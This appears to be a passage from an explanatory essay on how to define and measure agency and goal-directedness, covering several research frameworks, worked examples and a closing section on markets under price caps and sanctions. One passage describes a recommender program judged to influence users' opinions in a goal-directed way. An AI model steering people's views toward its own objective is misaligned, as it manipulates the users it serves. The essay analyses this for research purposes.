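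To avoid this, they suggest penalizing rules for computing time as well as length. Planning takes a lot of computing, but the model doesn't penalize agents for it, so almost everything may then look like an agent. They propose compensating by penalizing goals more heavily too, for example with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). Nothing in the theory justifies a factor of two in particular, and a different factor would change which systems count as agents and which as devices.

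Simon McGregor, who co-wrote the paper, later helped to show how much the approach depends on these weights. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and an imagined environment. The proof credits the system with the belief that any departure from what it actually does would ruin its chances of success forever. Observation alone therefore can't rule out the hypothesis that something is an agent, which McGregor and colleagues mention as a challenge for the Bayesian approach. The natural reply is that such a belief is a useless explanation and deserves almost no weight. They suspect so too, but their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better.

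### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same idea in Dennett but gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. It defines a decision as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by supposing that it optimizes that function. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse observes where the cheese is (S), moves left or right (D), and either gets the cheese or doesn't (T).

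To make the prediction we need to know what a mouse that wants cheese would do, and we shouldn't assume that it is good at getting any. MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which tells us to assume as little as possible beyond what we have stipulated. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is a single decision, these policies all have the form

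π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from move d in situation s. The number β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better move. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best move. The score is the amount by which the best of these policies out-predicts a blind guess among the n available moves:

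MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and that getting it is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction then gives the mouse an 80 percent chance of going toward the cheese, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts that perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on scores that come from a negative β.

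If we don't know what goal the system might have, we can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. This could be useful for a content recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences in a way nobody has thought of. The search uses a neural network to represent the utility function and can miss the best one, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

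Both versions were tested in a small grid where the direct route to the goal runs along a cliff and the wind sometimes blows the system toward the edge. For a one-square goal, the optimal policy scored 37.8 on the environment's own reward. A policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, and one that did so seven tenths of the time scored 0.003. The first drop is surprisingly steep, probably because the model uses maximum-entropy policies, which make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as likely to go over the cliff as in any other direction. The search over other utility functions found one for which the policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 26.1.

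Making the task easier lowered the score too. As the goal grew from one square to three, the optimal policy's score on the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four squares. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system is aiming at it. The search version stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described it better. A system can therefore always pursue an easy goal and still get a low score for it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and interpret the score as a measure of evidence.

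### Nothing is goal-directed toward what it can't affect

One of their results excludes many accidental goals. Suppose a mouse happens to turn left whenever it is about to rain. It isn't trying to bring about the rain, and the score should reflect that. The proof takes three steps:

1. If a system's decisions have no effect on the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, so there is only one level to achieve.
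2. The most random policy at that level is the one that chooses evenly among all n moves.
3. The best prediction is therefore also the blind guess, and the score is E[log(1/n) − log(1/n)] = 0.

The measure also gives the right result for the puck, provided we vary the balloon's position. If the balloon is on the left and right equally often and the puck always slides right, the prediction that the puck will go toward the balloon is wrong half the time. No value of β predicts the puck's direction better than chance, so the score is zero.

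A stone on a slope is more of a problem. Suppose we place a stone on hillsides that slope down to the left or right equally often. Let S be the lower side, D the direction in which the stone rolls, and T whether it reaches low ground. This has the same causal structure as the mouse example. The stone always rolls downhill, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching low ground, the same as a mouse that always gets the cheese. The proof doesn't rule out the stone, because the direction in which it rolls affects where it ends up.

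The problem is that MEG compares how well goals predict behaviour with how well random guessing does. Dennett asked whether goals predict better than physics does, and for the stone they don't. Orseau and colleagues include a rival description, so supplying a better rule can correct their method's result for the puck. A modified score could subtract how well the best simple rule predicts behaviour, but someone would again have to decide which rules count as simple.

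The score also depends on which variables we choose. Any deterministic system gets the highest possible score if we measure its goal-directedness toward its own actions, since we can always find a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness toward other variables, such as states of the environment. If we leave out the variable a system is aiming at, its score may be misleadingly low.

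### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three cases in which random behavior is supposedly as good as optimal behavior. In the first, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every strategy for getting cheese does equally well. In the second, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

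The proof already covers the first two cases. A mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese that doesn't exist, and a stone that can't move can't affect anything, so both score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the proof may cover the stone. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score for the missing cheese, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward it. That is true, but it isn't a problem for the proof, because a score of zero means that none of those behaviors is goal-directed.

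They are less sure about the black hole and say the answer depends on how we formalize the case. If we draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its final position, its decisions seem to affect the outcome, and the proof's stated premise no longer holds. But the argument works whenever every policy has the same expected utility. This is still true if utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, so the score is zero however we draw the diagram. If arriving sooner is worth more, the mouse's choices affect its utility, and a positive score is reasonable.

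The missing cheese does raise a difficulty, but it is the opposite of the one Rajcic and Søgaard describe. Someone who searches the whole house for keys they left at the office is certainly trying to find them, yet they score zero because nothing they do in the house will produce the keys. To get the right answer, we have to include other days when the keys were in the house. Dennett's stance handles the case more easily because it predicts people's behaviour from their beliefs, even false ones.

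The proof doesn't help with the next objection, which concerns how finely we specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Does it want to eat the cheese now, save it for later, or just stop being hungry? More generally, Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with the same n conditions and one more. If the extra condition has always been met whenever the other n were, both goals predict the same behavior and get the same score.

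MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only by affecting tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week for evidence, but the score can't show whether the system pursues a goal for its own sake or as a step toward something else.

This objection is strong against claims to know exactly what a system's goal is, but weaker against calling the system an agent. If "this cheese" and "any cheese" both predict the mouse's behaviour much better than any simple rule does, we have good reason to think the mouse is pursuing a goal, even if we can't say which one. The difference between the two goals matters when we want to predict what the mouse will do in a new situation, such as a shop full of cheese.

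Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A good move now depends on what the other mouse will do, which in turn depends on what that mouse expects of the first. But the score assumes a single decision-maker in surroundings that don't respond strategically. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

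### Looking for goals inside

If a system's behavior doesn't settle what its goal is, we might look for the goal inside the system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier on language models' internal activity to tell whether a model's training had rewarded only a few words or all of them. They treat rare rewards as a sign of goal-directedness because a system has to look further ahead to earn them. The classifier separated the two kinds of model even on a data set it hadn't seen. But the link between rare rewards and having a goal is an assumption, so the classifier may have detected only the style of training.

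Rajcic and Søgaard tested the general approach with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and used a second program to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The second program performed at chance, whether it could use only linear patterns or more complicated ones. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can do the same task in too many different ways.

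The result doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Two networks can do identical work with their units in a different order, so a weight in a given position needn't mean the same thing in both, and a program that compares raw weights will have trouble for that reason alone. Xu and Rivera used activity, which is a different kind of evidence from weights. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal. Evidence from language models now counts against the conclusion. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded the approximate location of a model's goal from its activity. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found a representation of a model's next sub-goal that they could transplant into another task.

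These findings don't refute another of their arguments. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow and find cheese that way, without representing cheese at all. What it is looking for then depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings, so we couldn't determine its goal by inspecting its brain alone. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on interventions, which are meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from systems with a mechanism that stores one.

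Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and that someone with a different model may get a different score. The puck's score fell from 0.87 to below 0.2 when we added one rule. But as with any choice of frame, this doesn't make the result a matter of taste, because two people who agree on the rules, the goals and their weights will calculate the same probability. People may reasonably disagree about which rules to include.

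### Verdicts on the standard cases

Orseau and colleagues themselves discuss the stone, the thermostat and a frozen Go program. The other verdicts follow from applying the two definitions.

| Case | Goals predict better than rules | MEG above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | Not when it falls, but a sliding stone can pass | Yes, on a slope |
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Yes, toward the set temperature |
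| Bacterium | Borderline | Yes, toward food |
| Firm | Probably | Yes, toward profit, if we can model its rivals |
| Frozen game-playing program | Yes | Yes, toward winning |

An adult walking to the shop for milk passes both tests. The bottle cap fails both because it can do only one thing. The device mixture predicts this one action with certainty, while the goal mixture assigns some probability to mistakes the cap can't make, so after ten steps the probability that the cap is an agent is 1/12. Its MEG is zero because a random guess is always right when there is only one option.

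The stone on the slope is a counterexample to MEG as a definition of agency, although MacDermott and colleagues offer it only as a measure of one aspect of agency. Comparing goals with rules works better, since a sensible list of rules corrects the mistake about the puck. However, the verdict can then change with the observer's knowledge. Many bacteria swim straight for a while and then tumble in a random direction, and they tumble less often when food is increasing. Someone who doesn't know this rule may predict a bacterium's behaviour best by assuming that it is looking for food. A biologist who knows the rule doesn't need to assume a goal, so the same bacterium, swimming in the same way, may be an agent for the first observer and a device for the biologist.

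## Does an agent have to change its behaviour when consequences change?

The two observers at the end of the last section disagree about the bacterium partly because they only watch it. They could also intervene, for example by preventing it from getting food when it swims toward it, and see whether it then swims differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

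The idea develops Dennett's view that reasons move agents. A firm charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew this, it would probably charge something else. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau's comparison of rules with goals can mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. The comparison made the same mistake about the puck. They add that it is not very informative when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, since no goal is much shorter to state than the choice itself.

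### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. It has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while everything else stayed the same. To find the arrows, we need interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of a system or its surroundings, made to see what else changes. A barometer tends to fall before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, so there is no arrow from the barometer to the storm.

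In the example that Kenton and colleagues use, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. It sets off to the left or right (D), which affects the square it ends up in (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U):

D → X → U

The mouse chooses a side, but the floor is icy, so it ends up there with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

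The three arrows and letters don't show how slippery the ice is or where the cheese tends to be. To include this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism for U is the cheese's usual location q, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. They also allow arrows between mechanisms, which causal modellers usually rule out because they assume that one mechanism can change without affecting another. For example, air gets colder with height by the same physical law in Peru as in the Netherlands, although their landscapes differ. But the cheese's usual location can affect how a mouse chooses, and an arrow from the mechanism for U to the mechanism for D represents this.

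The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

so it should go right. If we change q from 0.9 to 0.1, the two numbers swap and it should go left. A mouse that switches passes the test, and one that keeps going right fails it.

A change in consequences is a fair test only if it changes which choice is better. Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign only when p or q crosses one half. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still gives a 0.55 chance of reaching the cheese, against 0.45 for going left, so a mouse that ignores the change is still making the better choice. If the ice were so slippery that p dropped to 0.25, going left would be better even with the cheese usually on the right.

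The mouse also has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the same three squares many times. If the cheese's usual location changes for all the rounds, the mouse can learn from experience, and this counts as an intervention on a mechanism. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has settled on a policy, is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and we can't expect the mouse to respond. The experiment is easier with people, because we can tell them what has changed.

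### Finding the agents

The first of their algorithms draws the graph, including the mechanisms, from the results of interventions:

1. Choose two variables, hold all the others fixed, and change one of the two. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair in both directions, which makes 30 tests for the mouse's six variables.
2. Take each arrow between two mechanisms, say from A's to B's. Stop A from affecting anything further along, and check that B's mechanism still responds to A's.
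3. Stop B from affecting anything further along, and check that B's mechanism no longer responds.

An arrow is *terminal* if it passes both checks. The arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy fails the check in step 2, because the mouse would have no reason to care about the ice if its own position made no difference to whether it got the cheese. The mouse's position therefore matters only as a means. The arrow from the cheese's location to the policy passes both checks, because nothing lies beyond the cheese in the graph and the mouse would stop adjusting its policy if its choice of direction had no effect.

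The second algorithm finds agents by looking for terminal arrows. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and it is something an agent values for its own sake if one leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and valued variables connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and a graph with no terminal arrows contains no agents.

Step 3 solves a problem from the last section, where a stone on a slope scored as high for reaching low ground as a mouse did for getting cheese. We can treat the direction of the slope as a mechanism that the stone's direction responds to, just as the mouse's policy responds to the location of the cheese. If we always caught the stone and carried it to the same spot, whichever way it set off, it would still set off downhill. But a mouse that knew its choice made no difference would have no reason to follow the cheese from one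 side to the other. The stone's response doesn't depend on where it ends up, so the algorithm doesn't count the stone as an agent.

A later definition omits this step. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count something as an agent, relative to a utility function, if it makes a best response to every situation. As with the zero reward, anything is then an agent relative to a function that values all outcomes equally. To set such cases aside, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock in the pipe but not the stone on the slope, because the stone's direction changes with the slope and every direction is a best response when all outcomes are worth the same.

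Kenton's method can also show what a system is trying to influence. Consider a program that recommends articles and is scored on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. An earlier analysis concluded that the program had no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If the developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore what the program recommends. By their test, the program is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The ordinary causal graph is the same whether or not the model was fitted to past clicks, so the difference shows up only when the mechanisms are included.

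Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together find the right agents, given five assumptions. Some of these are demanding. Every agent must always choose the best policy available, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. When the assumptions fail, the method can miscount agents. It merges a person and a robot that share a single goal into one agent, and it can miss an agent that affects its own goal only by changing another agent's policy. The second error is troubling because manipulators can reasonably be described this way.

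### The rewired thermostat and the frozen program

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it running. The thermostat's actions now have the opposite effect, but its policy is the same, so it is not an agent.

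A game-playing program that has stopped learning fails for the same reason. If we changed the rules of chess so that giving checkmate lost the game, a program trained on the old rules would keep trying to give checkmate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent after training ends.

The consequences of their actions did shape both systems when they were created. An engineer who knew that the machine cooled the room would have wired the switch the other way round, and training under the new rules would have produced a program that avoided giving checkmate. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, and likewise the program and its training. They accept that this may seem inconvenient, but consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness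 to the process that created them.

It is partly right to consider how a system was created. Neither the thermostat nor the rock in the pipe can change, and both suit the result they produce. But if that result had required a different device, people would have built the thermostat differently, whereas the rock would have been the same. The creation process also matters for prediction while it is still running. If developers retrain a game-playing program every time the rules change, anyone who changes the rules should expect its play to change too.

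But the bottle cap together with its design process is then an agent for the same reason as the thermostat, since the cap's designers would make a wider cap if bottle makers widened the necks of their bottles. Kenton and colleagues come close to accepting this in an appendix example. If a modeller includes a thermometer and the accuracy of its readings but leaves out the designer's blueprint, the second algorithm labels the thermometer a decision, made for the sake of accurate readings. They find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But the designer made that decision, and the thermometer doesn't steer anything. Including the creation process shows that a thing was made for a purpose, which is true of caps and thermometers as well as thermostats.

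Treating a system and the process that created it as a single agent also changes what is being assessed. Commenting on *Discovering Agents*, a summary that the researchers posted on a discussion forum, one reader objected that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find this combination a strange candidate. The creation process may also be long finished. The engineer who designed the thermostat may have died years ago, and the program's training run may be over, but someone losing to the frozen program wants to know whether the program itself is an agent.

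The point about creation offers insight into where goals come from, but it is a weak reason to deny that the frozen program is an agent. The program can't cope with new rules, but it can still find another way to win when its opponent blocks one. This definition, like those that require self-maintenance, is therefore too narrow to be useful to anyone playing against the program.

Small changes to either system would also change whether it counts as an agent. If we added a part to the thermostat that reversed its switch whenever the room had moved away from the set temperature for ten minutes, the thermostat would recover from the rewiring without help from its designers and count as an agent by itself. A program trained on many variants of chess could read the rules before each game and play accordingly, without learning anything new. As Kenton and colleagues say, the claim about frozen policies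 usually but not always holds. It depends on what the policy receives as input.

### Does it matter how we draw the graph?

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that nothing in the definition determines which variables are mechanisms. Their mouse-and-cheese example has the same causal structure as the one above but treats the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse can observe. Kenton's algorithms find an agent if we label the mechanisms and no agent if we don't, although the mouse does the same things for the same reasons in both versions.

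Whether the frozen chess program changes its behaviour when consequences change depends on how we classify the pieces on the board. Suppose the opponent moves a knight to guard a square. Moving the queen there would have won before but now loses the queen, and the program chooses another move. If we treat the knight's position as part of the input, the program has applied the same policy to a new input. If we treat it as part of the mechanism that determines what queen moves lead to, the program has changed its behaviour because the consequences changed.

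Kenton and colleagues could best reply by distinguishing a change to all rounds from a change to one. In chess, for example, the rules stay the same from game to game while the position of the knight changes. This distinction gives the modeller some guidance, but it is hard to reconcile with how Kenton and colleagues treat people. They count humans as agents partly because we can tell a human what has changed, but a sentence is also an input. A person who hears once that the shop has moved can walk the other way without repeated trials. The reader on the forum made the related point that people can change their policy in response to a single event, so a model that keeps policies fixed within a round will misdescribe them. The modeller needs a reason for this choice of frame, as for any other.

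MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goal-directedness in ordinary causal graphs, with no mechanisms. They also consider Kenton's algorithm theoretical rather than practical to run on a real system. But they concede that their own measure, which shows how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a system normally meets, can give a high score to a false goal that coincides with the true one in those situations. A mouse that always finds its cheese under a yellow lamp might be after the cheese or the lamp. We could find out which by moving the lamp. They suggest applying their score to behaviour after such interventions, which might combine the advantages of both approaches, but they leave this to future work.

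### What a system must know to cope with change

To pass Kenton's test, a system only has to change its policy when some consequences change. Coping well with a wide range of changes is much harder. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to do this must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

They measure performance by *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one:

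δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

The changes are *local* interventions, which alter one variable without reference to the others, for example by setting it to a fixed value or reversing it. We can also combine such changes at random, and hide some of what the agent normally sees. The agent is told which change has occurred and must choose a policy without trying things out first. If its regret is zero for all these changes, its policies determine the complete causal graph of everything that affects the utility, along with all the probabilities. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate version, which may leave out weak causal links. The error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

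Levine explains the proof with a doctor's choice between two treatments. Suppose that treatment A works only on one form of a disease, curing 90 percent of those cases, and treatment B works only on the other form, curing 60 percent. Nobody can see which form a patient has, but the experimenter can set the proportion α of patients with the first form and tell the doctor what it is. The doctor should switch from B to A when

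0.9α = 0.6(1 − α)

which gives α = 0.4. An observer who doesn't know the cure rates can watch for the point at which the doctor switches. A switch at 0.4 means that the doctor treats A as one and a half times as effective against its form of the disease as B is against the other. Other interventions give other switching points, each of which fixes another piece of the doctor's model, until the observer has reconstructed all of it.

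Richens and Everitt compare their result with the good regulator theorem of 1970. That theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in the same way every time, and such a regulator can be trivial. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, but a thermostat controls a room's temperature quite well and contains almost nothing that deserves to be called a model. The new theorem concerns systems that continue to do well after the world has changed, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat.

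The theorem has several conditions:

- The best policy must depend on the state of the world, since otherwise there is nothing to adapt to.
- The agent must do well after local changes to all the variables in its environment, including hidden ones.
- The observer must already know the agent's utility function. Otherwise, as Levine notes, many pairs of a goal and a model would fit the same behaviour.
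- The environment must not be too finely balanced. If a variable affects only how widely the results vary, and not their average, the agent has no reason to respond to it and its policies reveal nothing about it.
- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the world that determine its utility.

The last condition is the most restrictive. It suits a doctor predicting which patients are at high risk, but it excludes the mouse, whose choice of direction matters only because it changes where the mouse ends up. It also excludes the rewired thermostat that Levine uses to introduce the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect that the condition isn't essential and mainly simplifies the proofs. Judging by its title, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, extends the theorem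 beyond this condition.

The proof that Adlam and colleagues cite is a companion theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, in *General agents contain world models* (2025). This theorem does cover agents that act on their surroundings, provided they can pursue many different goals, each made up of a series of sub-goals. According to Levine, one can estimate from such an agent's policy how likely each action is to lead to each new state, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sub-goals in a series. Four times as many sub-goals therefore halve the error, even for agents that usually fail. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything around them, and shows that goals built from only two different sub-goals are enough.

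This companion theorem makes the exclusion of frozen programs look even less natural. A program can take its goal as an input, so it can pursue many goals without further learning. If it does so well enough, its policy contains an accurate model of how its actions affect the world. Kenton's definition may still not count it as an agent, because the model describes the world the program was trained in and won't change when that world does.

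Neither theorem shows what happens inside a system. Levine stresses that an observer can work out the causal model from the agent's competent responses, but that the agent may not represent it in any recognizable form. A giant table of the right policies, like the tic-tac-toe program's table of moves, would also satisfy the theorem. Kenton's definition doesn't imply that every agent has a good model of its world either. The thermostat that can reverse its own switch is an agent by that definition, but it only ever learns whether the machine it controls heats or cools.

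### Verdicts on the standard cases

The table applies Kenton's definition to each system by itself, and then to the system together with the process that made it.

| Case | By itself | With the process that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No, unless someone chose it for a purpose |
| Bottle cap | No | Yes, with its designers |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with its designers |
| Bacterium | Probably not | Yes, with natural selection |
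| Firm | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen game-playing program | No, unless it can read new rules | Yes, with its training |

An adult walking to the shop for milk is an agent by this definition, because they would take another route if they learned that the shop had moved. The definition also classifies the stone and the bottle cap correctly, as long as we consider them by themselves.

The bacterium does worse on this test than on the one in the last section. Some bacteria swim toward chemicals that resemble food even when they can't digest them. If following a chemical stopped leading to food, a single bacterium would probably keep following it, while over many generations natural selection would favour bacteria that did something else. So the first column excludes both the bacterium and the frozen program, while the second includes both but also includes the bottle cap.

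The firm passes easily because it changes its prices when its customers change. It is less clear whether the agent is the firm or just the people who set its prices. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating a group as a single agent when doing so correctly predicts how it will respond to interventions. They tested this on five simulated countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that each voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 88.6 percent when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9.3 percent when a randomly chosen citizen decided. By this standard, a firm's claim to be an agent depends on how it makes decisions, and the claim would be weak if a randomly chosen employee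 set the price each day.

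## Is a market an agent?

A market has no procedure for making decisions, yet when governments try to control one, what they suppress often comes back in another form. Zarncke's essay on the invisible hand gives price caps, trade bans and collapsed currencies as examples. The essay contains no measurements, but economists have studied price caps and trade bans closely.

### What happens when governments block a market

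In 1979 and 1980 the US government controlled petrol prices firm by firm, so stations in the same area charged different amounts. According to RAND's *Market behavior under partial price controls*, queues and changes in the quality of service then did the balancing that prices normally do. Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie, two economists, saw a natural experiment in this. A driver could wait for cheap petrol at one station or pay more at a neighbouring station with no queue. Suppose a driver buys q gallons, saves d dollars a gallon by waiting t hours, and values time at w dollars an hour. Waiting is just worthwhile if

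w · t = d · q

For example, someone who saves 15 cents a gallon on 10 gallons saves $1.50. If that person's time is worth $6 an hour, it makes sense to wait up to 15 minutes. *Value of time* (Wolff, 2014) reports that Deacon and Sonstelie used data on 170 drivers to estimate that drivers valued their time at about 78 percent of their gross wage. The true figure may be lower, because people also pay to avoid the annoyance of queuing.

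The wait is the same however much petrol a driver buys, so drivers have a reason to buy more on each visit. *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989) adds the cost of doing so to the value of the time spent in queues. The total was 116 percent of what the controls had transferred from suppliers to consumers, so drivers lost more by competing for cheap petrol than they saved by buying it. Waiting time had taken the place of a higher price, and we can explain this without supposing that anything aimed to restore that price. A queue grows until no other driver thinks it worth joining.

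Hungary capped petrol and diesel at 480 forints a litre in November 2021. In *Impact of Hungary's Fuel Price Cap*, Szepes and Keresztély estimated that the cap raised diesel consumption by 6.8 percent and petrol consumption by 4.5 percent over the following year. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison cases that stands in for Hungary without the cap. By December 2022 a sign at one station limited customers to two litres at the capped price, and The Slovak Spectator's *Hungarians head to Slovakia as petrol pumps run dry* (2022) describes drivers crossing the border to fill up. The government abolished the cap that month, after what Euronews (2022) called a wave of panic-buying.

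When Hungary introduced another fuel price cap in March 2026, it set the maximum wholesale price equal to the retail price. Consumption rose again. *Protected fuel price* (Matheika, 2026) reports that the stations' margin disappeared and many small independent stations became unprofitable. The government then sold them fuel from its emergency reserve at a lower price so that they could earn something on each litre.

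When its prices are capped, a market does not keep allocating goods as it did before by other means. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) examines a survey of American petrol stations from February 1974, when the country was short of about 9 percent of its usual supply. Of the stations surveyed, 10.1 percent had run out of fuel and another 27.6 percent were limiting purchases. But the shortage was very uneven. More than 90 percent of stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts were rationing fuel, while Idaho and Montana reported no problems.

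With free prices, drivers in Connecticut would have bid up the price until it was worth diverting tankers from Idaho. Under a cap, a supplier earned the same from a gallon in either state, so a one-cent difference in delivery costs could redirect the entire flow. Albrecht and his co-authors simulated 100 cities with a price cap at 80 percent of the market-clearing price, at which supply equals demand. About 30 cities received no petrol, and which ones went without depended on the random delivery costs. For the 1974 crisis, they estimate that sending petrol to the wrong places did roughly 1 to 9 times as much harm as the overall reduction in supply. The government was also allocating fuel based on 1972 sales, so the market alone didn't produce the pattern. Albrecht and his co-authors reply that the cap had created the demand for that programme.

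Trade bans also provoke a response, though its size varies. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, studied monthly exports from the European Union and the UK after Russia invaded Ukraine. They compared sanctioned goods with other goods, Russia's neighbours with the rest of the world, and the months before and after the sanctions. New routes appeared within two to four months. Exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose by 20 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods, and many shipments never arrived, apparently because they stayed in Russia on the way. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025), the same economists estimate that these two methods offset less than 10 percent of the sanctions' impact, although the share exceeded 50 percent for many products.

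Evasion seems to have been more common under the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

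Trade can continue after a currency fails. When the Zimbabwean dollar collapsed in 2008, many shopkeepers and customers switched to American dollars and South African rand, and the government legalized this the following year. Zarncke is therefore right that exchange often continues after someone blocks its usual form, but the sanctions on Russia show that the amount of exchange may fall sharply.

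### Four criteria that a river also meets

Zarncke rejects explicit goals as the test of agency, since we attribute agency to animals without knowing whether they have any, and suggests four questions that an observer could answer:

1. Does the system persist and adapt when its surroundings change?
2. Do past interactions affect its later behaviour in ways that we can't reduce to any one participant?
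3. Do different interventions produce different, structured responses, or does the system just get worse?
4. Does the pattern recover after a disruption?

For markets, the answer to most of these questions is yes. Americans kept buying petrol under the price controls, but they queued for it instead of paying higher prices. Past trades continue to affect a market through stocks, contracts and debts, and no single trader holds all of these. The response also depends on the intervention, since a price cap leads to queues and a trade ban leads to new routes. Recovery is less certain. Sanctions can suppress most of a trade for years, although posted prices ration fuel again once a government lifts a cap.

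A river also passes. It persists for thousands of years and runs faster or slower with the rain. Past floods have shaped its bed, which steers today's water, and no single stone or drop contains that history. If engineers build a dam, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point. If they build embankments instead, the river runs higher between them and may flood a town further down. If they straighten the channel and leave it alone, the river often starts to form bends again.

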